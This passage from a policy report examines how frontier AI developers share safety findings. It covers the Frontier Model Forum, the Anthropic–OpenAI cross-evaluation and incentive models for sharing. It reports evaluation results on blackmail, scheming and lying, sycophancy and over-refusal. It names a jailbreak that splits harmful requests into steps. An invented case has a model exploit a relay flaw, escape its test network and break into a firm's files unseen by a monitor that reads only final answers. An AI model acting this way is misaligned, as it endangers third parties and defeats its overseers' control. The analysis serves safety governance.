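AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* adds that the successful attacks, apparently in the same tests, combined simple techniques that were already public. If so, the weaker developers may have needed the stronger developers' defences more than another warning. The FMF says its members have shared safety protocols, which could include defences, but it has not described the protocols.

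### Sharing to stop rivals copying models

The most detailed public example of companies using the FMF to deal with a current problem concerns distillation, which means training a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher" model. Distillation often costs far less than building a model from scratch, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They call it adversarial distillation when an outsider uses it to copy a model in breach of the provider's terms of service.

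On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts to copy their models, especially by Chinese competitors. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a fuller version of the story, adds that OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

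The reports don't describe what the companies exchange. It may well be information about suspicious accounts, because anyone copying a model needs a very large number of answers and may collect them from several providers. The reports also don't specify whether this sharing takes place under the 2025 agreement. It could fall under the agreement's category of threats, which covers unauthorised access to models.

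The case shows that close rivals can use the FMF to work on a shared problem. But each company has a strong financial reason to take part. The Star, again citing an unnamed source, reports that US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit. A company also risks little embarrassment by reporting the copying, since it is the victim.

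Companies also have a safety reason to share information about distillation. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities to the copy without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model openly, criminals can use it with no safeguards to stop them. This is a serious concern, but because sharing here serves both safety and profit, the case can't show what companies would do when the two conflict. A better test would be whether a developer would tell its rivals that its own model had escaped during testing because of its staff's carelessness, and the distillation case is weak evidence that it would.

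### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three FMF members are now planning another body, which could write rules for reporting incidents. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself.

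In September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing such a body in private. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

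The companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, as Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House had told the companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

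According to Asianet Newsable's summary of The Information's report, the new body would support outside organisations that test models before release, set qualifications for independent auditors and write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. The planners have not agreed on whether the body should test models itself, since CAISI already does so, though some of them think CAISI lacks the resources to do it thoroughly.

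The work on incidents and commitments could matter most for information sharing. A promise to "work toward information sharing" would be much easier to check if the new body specified that a developer must tell the others about a model's escape within, say, 72 hours. But none of these accounts specifies whether companies would report incidents to the new body, to a government or to one another. Stan adds that the companies have not said what powers the new body would have to enforce its standards.

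*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan by 李, reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that the standards would become a barrier to smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Someone who had worked with the FMF was also doubtful, telling The Information that companies and policy makers sometimes create a new body to answer public concern without solving the problem.

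A news aggregator's claim that the companies had already launched a joint body is unconfirmed. OpenAI's statement and The Information's report both describe work in progress, and no launch announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had come to light by December 2026. Companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so they may have to choose them before the new body exists to decide who is qualified.

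## Sharing safety findings without exposing commercial secrets

How much a safety finding reveals to rivals depends on how the developer discovered it. Sharing a finding that anyone with a paid account could have made reveals little, because rivals can get accounts too. If the finding required access to an unreleased model or to the training process, a useful report will probably reveal something about that model or process.

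### What a rival could infer

The table ranks six kinds of finding from least to most revealing. The examples are invented, and the ranking is a matter of judgement.

| Finding | Example | What a rival could infer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of compromise (a technical trace of an attacker) | An internet address behind hundreds of fake accounts | That someone targeted the company, and what its staff look for | Very low |
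| Attack pattern | A jailbreak that splits a harmful request into harmless steps | Which safeguard failed, and perhaps that it checks messages one at a time | Low |
| Test method | Questions and a scoring guide for help with dangerous pathogens | Which risks worry the company, and what result would alarm it | Low to medium |
| Root cause of an incident | A monitor missed an escape because it read only the model's final answers | How the company builds its test systems, and how carefully | Medium, but high if the cause lies in training |
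| Dangerous capability of an unreleased model | The next model can find unknown software flaws without help | How far the company has got, and that the goal is within reach | High |
| Training method that improves safety | A way of rewarding a model that halves successful jailbreaks | How to do the same, and perhaps how to make a model better at its work | Very high |

A developer that warns others about a dangerous capability in its model also reveals what the model can do, which is a commercial secret, so leaving out how the model acquired the capability protects only part of the secret.

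Kolt and colleagues drew up sample lists for cybersecurity and biology that try to set out in detail who should receive which information. Only governments would learn which hardware, cloud providers and data centres a company uses for training. Both governments and other developers would receive the results of attempts to break into the company's systems, and full reports on any theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

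Safety findings are harder to separate from commercial secrets in biology. Only governments would receive the list of biological training data, but other developers would hear about a decision to leave out papers on dangerous biology, because Kolt and colleagues count it as a safeguard. Those developers would also learn how testers had fine-tuned a model and which tools they had given it. These details help a rival repeat the test, but they may also help it improve its own model's performance.

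### Ways to protect the sensitive part

The simplest way to protect commercial secrets is to leave out detail. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report should describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. This works well if a badly configured network caused the incident, but if the cause was something in the training, the report omits what other developers most need to learn.

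A company can also delay sharing its findings, which protects launch plans and unreleased products. Delay works best for findings about capabilities, because anyone can test what a model can do once it is on sale. But delaying a report of a jailbreak leaves other companies with the same weakness exposed. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise from cybersecurity, in which companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws and have a period to fix them before the public finds out. The compromise fails if an attacker finds the flaw during that period. A developer could reduce the harm by telling its rivals at once and delaying only the public report.

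Removing a developer's name from an incident report hides its identity but still reveals what went wrong. Avin and colleagues propose that developers disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party, which would need a secure portal and open rules on how it collects reports and removes names. Without the name, recipients can't tell whether the incident happened at a company whose systems resemble their own. They also can't question the source directly, although the third party could relay questions and answers.

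The intermediary could publish only totals, but these can also reveal an individual company's figure. If just two companies contributed to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

Companies can also give different recipients different amounts of detail, which Kolt and colleagues call differential disclosure. They would also apply it within governments, so a company might report a dangerous biological capability to some agencies but not others. Governments with good security would learn who submitted reports that other developers receive anonymously. The company has to write and check several versions of each report, and a leak from the best-informed recipient would reveal what the other versions withhold.

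Marking schemes set how far recipients may share information. Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four main labels. Red restricts a message to the people who receive it, amber lets them pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, green lets them share it within their professional community, and clear sets no limit. Recipients still see everything in the message, and the sender relies on their good faith. The labels can also make a problem harder to fix, because someone at Google who receives a red message can't forward it to the engineer who maintains the faulty filter. The labels don't restrict how recipients use the information, which is why the FMF agreement does.

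Secure multiparty computation is a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Avin and colleagues mention it as a way for auditors to check a company's claims. Developers could also use it to find out whether any two of them had banned the same customer, without exchanging customer lists. The parties learn only the result they agreed to calculate, so the method suits matching known attackers better than explaining a strange failure.

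### Why anonymity is weak among six companies

De-identification works best when many people could have written the report. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but an FMF member that receives an anonymous report knows it came from one of five other companies.

Clues quickly improve a reader's odds of identifying the company that wrote a report. Suppose a clue is four times as likely to appear in a report from one particular company as in a report from any other. If there are *n* equally likely sources, and *k* independent clues of this strength all point to the same company, the chance that it is the source is 4^*k* / (4^*k* + *n* − 1). With five possible sources, one clue raises the chance from 20% to 50%, and a second raises it to 80%. In a scheme with 100 members, the same two clues would raise it from 1% to only 14%.

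The timing of an anonymous report can reveal who sent it. If a company suspends a feature on Tuesday and a report about that kind of feature arrives on Thursday, rivals will suspect a connection. Kolt and colleagues warn that the tests described in a report can also reveal which developer ran them. If the report describes a jailbreak, a rival can try it on the other companies' public models. If it works on only one of them, or recently stopped working on one, that company probably sent the report.

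To keep companies anonymous, an intermediary could rewrite their reports in a standard style, remove product details, and release the reports in monthly batches. Each step delays the reports or makes them less useful. Companies most want anonymity for their most embarrassing incidents, but those also tend to have the most distinctive details, which make the company easier to identify.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

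In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different approach known as reciprocal testing, in which each company tested the other's models for safety. Neither had to describe its training or disclose an incident, because the findings came from the other company's tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In June and early July, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI tested the two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models (OpenAI, 2025).

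Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model. All six models were already on sale. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic could not use tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. The companies exchanged results to catch misunderstandings before publishing their reports on 27 August.

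*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager) describes a similar setup, called structured access, in which outside researchers use an API to get the minimum access their work requires.

In Anthropic's main test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played users in simulated conversations. Another Claude model scored the results, which were averaged over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged cooperation. A simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more. OpenAI's o3 was more cautious, though it wrongly refused requests in about 4% of conversations, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed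 some sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), and some models eventually encouraged simulated users who appeared delusional.

In a separate scenario built to tempt models into blackmail, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had altered the scenario for those two models, so their figures can't be compared with those of the other models. The report is inconsistent about o4-mini. Its opening summary rates the model as at least as well aligned as Claude overall, but its account of the main test lists o4-mini among the models that did worse in many respects.

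OpenAI tested four things:

- **Obeying the right instructions.** Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 on a test of keeping a password secret. The Claude models also did best when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions.
- **Resisting jailbreaks.** OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises. The Claude models scored somewhat below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.
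- **Avoiding invented facts.** Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also invented more.
- **Scheming.** OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether a model would misbehave and then lie about it. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 did so least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies overall.

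Both companies warn against treating these results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better and had built many of its tests around their weaknesses. Anthropic's test software suited Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. Because both companies had relaxed some filters, the results don't show what users of ChatGPT or Claude would have experienced.

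Both companies learned from the exercise while keeping their training methods private. Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on, but OpenAI valued the unusual scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues found ways to improve Anthropic's own tests, but they expect such exercises to remain a small part of the company's safety work, because running them takes a lot of organising and requires skill with unfamiliar models. They think publishing test materials would reach more developers. OpenAI suggests that standard test software would make the exercise easier to repeat.

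The drawback of this privacy was that neither company examined the other's unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports were published, so readers got a detailed account of models that OpenAI had already begun to replace.

The reports also show the limits of redaction and anonymity. Anthropic blanked out the name of a biological weapon in one excerpt, but the text introducing the excerpt appears to name it. The Claude model that scored the conversations was not supposed to be told which model it was judging, but in rare cases the model under test gave its own name. OpenAI's excerpts from o3's reasoning repeat odd words such as "vantage" and "overshadow", so a specialist might recognise the model even with its name removed.

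### The dispute over access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude between the tests and the reports, and the news became public on 1 August 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic considered this a breach of its terms, which ban customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard industry practice.

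According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and requests involving self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The tests on self-harm and abuse material look like ordinary safety testing, but Anthropic could not easily tell from the requests alone whether a company checking how often Claude refuses them was looking for a weakness that both companies share or for a score to beat.

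Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI said it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return. The dispute does not appear to have affected the joint exercise, since testing had already finished and both reports came out as planned.

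### A second agreement that may have collapsed

The companies later discussed a more formal arrangement, which The Information reported on 21 September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), the agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models. Neither would have kept data from the tests.

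The ban on keeping data would have addressed one commercial fear, that a rival might train its own model on the answers. It would also have made the tests less useful, because a company that deletes the conversations can't re-examine them when it discovers a new kind of failure. And it would have been hard to check that a rival had deleted everything.

Reports conflict on what happened to the agreement. Rai and the Mint article *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* both describe ongoing talks. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote two days after Rai that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contracts stage. That claim comes from a single investment site, though the word "neared" in The Information's headline is more consistent with a failed deal than with continuing talks. Neither company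 had announced a signed agreement or a second round of tests by December 2026.

Mint also describes an alternative, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match. Independent evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees have. They could examine much more than a rival with an API account, possibly including unreleased models. Commercial secrets would also be safer with them than with a competitor, but rivals would learn only what the evaluators were free to share.

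### One incident, four versions

An invented incident shows how these methods work together. A developer called Alder is training a new model, Alder 5, which it plans to launch in March. Alder rewards the model for finishing tasks quickly. In the sixth week, staff set it a hacking exercise on a network that is closed except for a relay server, through which the model can download software. The model finds an unknown flaw in the relay, reaches the internet and breaks into a logistics company's files to look for the answer to the exercise. Alder's alarm checks only the model's final answers, so it doesn't go off. An engineer notices the break-in 31 hours later because the cloud-computing bill is unusually large.

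Alder's full internal report contains all of this. The table shows what it might send to everyone else.

| Fact | Government | Rival developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and launch date | Alder 5, week six of training, March launch | "A model in testing" | "A model in testing" |
| Reward for speed | Full description | Left out | Left out |
| Flaw in the relay | Full details, to the cybersecurity agency only | Product name and how to block the route; details after its maker fixes it | Product name, after the fix |
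| Company whose files the model entered | Name | Left out | Left out unless the company agrees |
| Why the alarm failed | It read only final answers | It read only final answers | "Monitoring failed" |
| Time to discovery | 31 hours, through a bill | More than a day, by chance | More than a day |
| Repairs | Full description | Full description | General description |

The government can make sure the logistics company knows about the break-in and the relay's maker fixes the flaw. Because it knows the launch date, it can also ask to test Alder 5 before March. If two other developers report similar escapes and also reward speed, the government is the only recipient that can spot the connection. It could then warn the whole industry without naming anyone.

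Rival developers can act on the version they receive the same day. They can check whether they use the same relay and whether their alarms read only final answers. But they will not learn that the reward for speed may have encouraged the model to look for shortcuts, so they may repair their networks and keep training models the same way. Alder could pass on most of that lesson by adding that "training may have encouraged shortcuts", without describing the reward.

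The time to discovery, 31 hours, is sensitive because it shows rivals how slow Alder's staff were and, less obviously, suggests that the model may have worked unaided for more than a day. Rounding the figure hides very little of this. Leaving it out would hide more, but then rivals would not know how long a silent alarm can go unnoticed.

The public version is the least informative. Researchers can still use it to count the incident and compare how long different companies take to notice such escapes, but outsiders can't judge whether the repairs were good enough. Publishing it under Alder's name would also identify Alder as the source of any anonymous version sent to rivals, because both describe a model that escaped during testing and went unnoticed for more than a day. Before sending out any of the three versions, Alder therefore has to decide whether to stay anonymous.

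## Why developers hold information back

Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose model escaped during testing, could remove every commercial secret from its report. It would still have reasons not to send it, because Alder would bear nearly all the burden of sharing while its rivals got most of the benefit.

### Who pays and who benefits

The most certain drawback of sharing is the staff time it takes. Engineers have to reconstruct what happened, security staff have to remove dangerous details, and lawyers have to look for anything that could bring a lawsuit or an antitrust complaint. Alder needs many of the same people to finish the model due to launch in March.

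The report could also damage Alder's reputation, because it shows how slow Alder was to notice the break-in. If that became known, a bank choosing an AI supplier might prefer a rival that has reported nothing, even if the rival has had worse incidents. Avin and colleagues expect developers to fear this most when they can't trust competitors to share incidents too.

Sending the report in confidence lowers this risk, but confidential reports can leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives an example from January 2003. Next Generation Software Services had reported software flaws to CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. The company accused CERT of passing the information to third parties, including potential competitors, and cut its ties with the centre.

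Developers also worry about how investors will react. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites research which found that share prices fell significantly after companies announced some kinds of security breach. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all publicly traded. A private developer that plans to list its shares has a similar reason for caution, because bad news shortly before the listing could lower the offering price. However, the research concerned ordinary breaches, and investors might react more or less strongly to an escaped AI model.

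Sharing can also reduce a company's lead. If Alder warns its rivals in February about a model it will launch in March, they learn that a launch is probably near and can bring forward their own. Release schedules may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2025 when GPT-5 was weeks from launch, tested only models already on sale. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) describes a less obvious disadvantage. A company that shares a defence gives up the chance to gain customers from a competitor that would otherwise have suffered the attack.

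Alder gets little in return for sharing its report. By the time it writes the report, it has already repaired its alarm. The report helps developers whose alarms still have the same fault. As long as the others keep sending it their reports, a rival can benefit just as much without ever reporting anything, which economists call free riding.

### When cooperation is rational

Cooperation is possible despite free riding. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask when competing developers would invest in safety if each expected the others to do the same. Their reasoning also applies to sharing information.

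Imagine two companies that must each decide whether to share. Each company estimates the probability, *p*, that the other will share. It should share if

*p* × (value if both share) + (1 − *p*) × (value of sharing alone)

is greater than

*p* × (value of withholding while the other shares) + (1 − *p*) × (value if both withhold).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies are each deciding whether to share information. A company gains 4 if both share, loses 2 if it alone shares, gains 3 if it alone withholds, and gains nothing if both withhold. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the other sharing, its expected gain is 6*p* − 2 from sharing and 3*p* from withholding, so it should share if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

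Now suppose that withholding while the other shares is worth 5 instead of 3. The company then does better by withholding whether or not the other shares, so no amount of trust is enough to make it share. Because the other company faces the same choice, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 4 if both had shared.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table applies them to sharing.

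| Factor | Meaning | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to share | A record of useful warnings from every member |
| Shared upside | Companies gain more when all of them share | Reports detailed enough to act on |
| Low exposure | A company loses less if it shares alone | Removing names, and limits on how rivals use a report |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by keeping quiet while others share | Excluding members who only listen |
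| Shared downside | Companies lose more when nobody shares | A risk that one accident brings strict rules for all |

In the first version of the example, improving any one of the last four factors by one point lowers the trust a company needs from 67% to 50%. The factors also reinforce one another. If a company has less to lose from sharing, its rivals have more reason to expect it to share, which makes them more willing to share too. Distrust can spread in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if members fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

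Askell and colleagues assume that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage. They admit that this may not hold, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they find implausible but useful as a worst case. If both assumptions hold, a close race makes cooperation harder, because a small advantage could decide who comes first.

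*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a more recent model of this race, in which each developer keeps the full gain from moving faster but counts only its own share of the common danger. In this model, the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it leaves companies free to decide how much effort to put into research. The model is simplified and considers only cases in which all the developers behave alike. If it is right, companies that signed the Accord still have as much reason as before to protect their lead.

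### Two models from computer security

Economists studied similar choices in computer security long before frontier developers began sharing information. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can have the same structure as those in information security, so the older economic models are a reasonable place to start.

Gordon and colleagues study two companies that each spend money to prevent a security breach. When one shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other. The researchers deliberately leave out competition, so neither company gains or loses when the other suffers a breach. Any reluctance to share must therefore have a cause other than competition.

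In a simple case of their model, with invented figures, each company would spend $10 million on security if it were alone, and each dollar one company spends is worth 50 cents to the other if they share information. If both share, each spends about $6.7 million and is as safe as if it had spent $10 million alone.

Now one company stops sharing but still receives the other's information. The other company gets no help, so it has to spend the full $10 million. That spending gives the first company $5 million worth of protection, so it needs to spend only $5 million itself. It is as safe as before and has saved about $1.7 million. The other company has the same reason to stop sharing. Once both stop, each is back to spending $10 million.

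Gordon and colleagues show that this happens more generally. When two companies can each choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. Both would be better off if someone could enforce sharing at no cost, though they might then spend so much less on security that breaches became more likely. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said their company notified an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body through which companies in one sector exchange security warnings.

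One proposed remedy is for the sharing body to charge each member for the losses other members suffer and pay each member a fixed subsidy in return. A company that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the resulting damage. The body would need to know how large the losses were and how likely they would have been if everyone had shared. That would be hard to estimate for a theft of customer records, and far harder for an attack that an AI model had helped someone plan.

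Gal-Or and Ghose include competition and reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two companies that sell similar products decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A company that shares can lose customers if news of its breaches leaks. But customers have more confidence in a company when they know that its rival is sharing information with it.

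A company that shares therefore increases demand for its rival's product. It can still benefit, because the rival can then charge more, which puts less pressure on the company to cut its own price. Sharing is most attractive when the products are close substitutes, because a price war would hurt those companies most. Larger companies also share more. When one company shares more, the other responds by sharing more and spending more on security, whereas in the model by Gordon and colleagues it would spend less.

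These results hold only if sharing information makes customers more willing to buy. If it makes them less willing, neither company shares anything. Even in the first case, companies share less than would maximise their combined profits, and the amount that would be best for society is higher still.

The hopeful result may not apply well to frontier AI. Customers can't reward developers for sharing information if they can't see it happen. Developers also compete on capability and release dates, so helping a rival may not ease competition as it does when companies compete mainly on price.

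Developers may also be less willing to share safeguards that would lower a rival's running costs. Gal-Or and Ghose find that companies have less reason to share if doing so lowers a rival's cost for each sale, because the rival can then cut its prices. Many AI safeguards check every request, so they cost more as use grows. If Anthropic gave OpenAI a filter that worked as well as its current one but cost less to run, OpenAI could charge less for its service, but a warning about a jailbreak would not have that effect.

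### Sharing month after month

Both security models cover a single round of decisions, but FMF members deal with one another repeatedly. A company that withholds a finding today may lose access to useful warnings later. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative.

Suppose *n* companies each make one safety finding a month. A company that shares its finding loses *c*, and each of the other companies gains *b*. If everyone shares, each company's net gain is (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* a month. With six companies, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, that is 5 − 2 = 3.

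In a single month, a company does better by withholding, because it saves the cost of sharing and still receives the other five findings. Naghizadeh and Liu describe the same one-month game and also find that no company shares.

Now suppose the other members have a probability *q* of discovering that a company withheld something, and that they permanently exclude it if they do. The company would then lose its gain from membership in every later month. It gives each month less weight than the month before, multiplying by a discount factor, *d*. If *d* is 0.9, a gain next month counts for 90% as much as the same gain now, and a gain the month after counts for 81%. All later months together count for *d*/(1 − *d*) times as much as this one, which is nine times when *d* is 0.9.

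Sharing is worthwhile if the saving from withholding is no greater than the expected loss:

*c* ≤ [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × *q* × [(*n* − 1)*b* − *c*]

With the numbers above, the company saves 2 by withholding and would lose 9 × 3 = 27 if excluded. It therefore shares if the chance of discovery is at least 2/27, or about 7%. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Type of finding | Cost of sharing (*c*) | Discount factor (*d*) | Monthly gain if all share | Chance of discovery needed (*q*) |
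|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and cheap to share | 2 | 0.9 | 3 | 7% |
| Frequent but embarrassing | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 44% |
| Frequent and very embarrassing | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Even 100% is not enough |
| Rare but cheap to share | 2 | 0.5 | 3 (each time findings arise) | 67% |

A higher cost makes sharing harder because it increases what a company saves by withholding and reduces what membership is worth. At a cost of 4.6, all six companies would still be slightly better off if everyone shared, but the threat of exclusion can't make them share.

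Companies have less reason to share rare findings because the penalty for withholding them comes later. If *d*, the weight a company gives to the next exchange relative to the current one, is 0.9 for findings that arise every month, it falls to about 0.5 for findings that arise every six or seven months. A company that withholds one of these rarer findings benefits immediately and would not lose anything from the other companies for about half a year.

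Jailbreaks and attackers' internet addresses are frequent and fairly easy to share. Rivals may also find the same jailbreak or meet the same attacker, and wonder why nobody warned them. An escape caused by careless staff is rare and embarrassing, and perhaps only the company's own employees know about it. Members of a sharing scheme could therefore exchange jailbreaks every week and never hear about an escape. The FMF members' cooperation against rivals who copy their models fits this pattern.

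It is hard to make withholding more likely to be discovered, because outsiders can't see the information that sharing is meant to reveal. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that an independent body could rate how complete each company's reports are, or that companies could tell one another when they suspect someone of withholding. They show that either method can support sharing, despite making mistakes, if companies care enough about the future. The auditors required by the White House Accord could perhaps provide such ratings, but under the Accord they report to each company's own board.

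### What happens when the assumptions change

In the calculation, every company gains the same amount from the others' findings. That is unlikely in practice, because a company with strong defences probably learns less from its rivals than they learn from it, as the 2026 competition to attack AI agents suggested. If each finding is worth only 0.5 to the company with the best defences, and that company loses 2 by sharing, its monthly gain falls from 3 to 0.5 and the required chance of discovery rises from 7% to 44%. If each finding is worth only 0.4, it gains nothing from membership. The company whose warnings are most useful to the others may therefore have the least reason to stay.

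Companies outside the group avoid the drawbacks of sharing and may win customers from a member whose incidents become known. An excluded company can still learn from published research and from people it hires. If these sources were worth 2 a month to it, exclusion would leave it only 1 a month worse off, and the required chance of discovery would rise from 7% to 22%.

The other members may also be reluctant to exclude anyone. If five companies expel the sixth, each receives one fewer finding a month, and its gain falls from 3 to 2, so they will be tempted to let the sixth back in. If a company expects to return after two months, the required chance of discovery rises to 39% when the company loses 2 by sharing a finding. When it loses 4, even certain discovery is not enough.

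Permanent exclusion is a harsh penalty for a mistake. A company's staff may miss an incident, and its rivals may think the company hid it. If an honest company had a 5% chance of wrongful exclusion each month, membership would be worth less to everyone, and the chance of discovering a real case would have to rise from 7% to about 16% to keep companies sharing. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness so that one misunderstanding doesn't lead to escalating distrust. Too much forgiveness weakens the threat that keeps companies sharing. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance exactly what they must report, which would make it easier to tell a mistake from a broken promise.

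Some findings will become public whatever the company does. Suppose an embarrassing incident would do the company 4 units of harm if others learned of it, and there is an even chance that they will learn of it anyway. Withholding it then avoids only 2 units of harm on average, so the chance of being caught above which sharing is the better choice falls from 44% to 22%. If the news comes out, rivals will probably also realise that the company hid it. The chance of being caught is therefore about 50%, which is above the threshold, so the company should share.

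The risk of discovery may help explain why Anthropic reported that its models had broken into other organisations' systems in 2026, since those organisations might have noticed the break-ins and traced them back to Anthropic. The company might have reported them anyway, but a developer can more easily stay silent when a model escapes from a test and reaches only the developer's own servers.

### Why developers share anyway

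A serious accident at one company could harm all of them. If one developer's model helped someone attack a hospital network, customers might lose confidence in every developer, and governments might restrict them all. Fear of shared punishment has also led American reactor operators to put pressure on one another. A developer that warns its rivals therefore partly protects itself. In the example, if each of the five warnings were worth 0.4 to the sender, together they would offset the loss of 2, and the company would share without any threat of exclusion.

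A developer might gain customers after a rival's small failure, but after a disaster it would probably lose them, as would the rest of the industry. Companies should therefore be most willing to share warnings about weapons and major cyberattacks, provided the warning doesn't reveal too much about an unreleased model. But a company counts only the damage it would suffer itself, so it may share less about even these dangers than the public would want.

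A company can also win trust by being open about its failures. After testing each other's models in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published unflattering results about their own, which gave readers some reason to believe the rest of their reports. Private sharing wins less trust because customers never see it.

One company's openness can encourage others to share. Gal-Or and Ghose find that both companies share more when one commits first, because that company knows the other will follow. Something similar happened in 2026 when OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on access for outside evaluators, though this promise did not commit either company to tell the other about incidents.

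Employees may push for sharing too. Askell and colleagues point out that the people who run and work for AI companies care about the effects of their products, and that employees in the technology industry have already shown this. Safety researchers at different companies often work on the same problems, and many would want to warn a colleague elsewhere about a dangerous flaw. They also change jobs, so someone who knows about a hidden incident may soon work for a rival, which raises the chance of discovery even without an auditor. But the same employees may own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to want a launch to go smoothly.

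## Antitrust, liability and other legal limits

Even when a developer's engineers and executives want to warn a rival, its lawyers may object. Most of the public debate has been about antitrust law, but a candid report about an accident can also become evidence in a lawsuit, or reveal something the company promised a customer it would keep secret.

### How antitrust law treats talk between rivals

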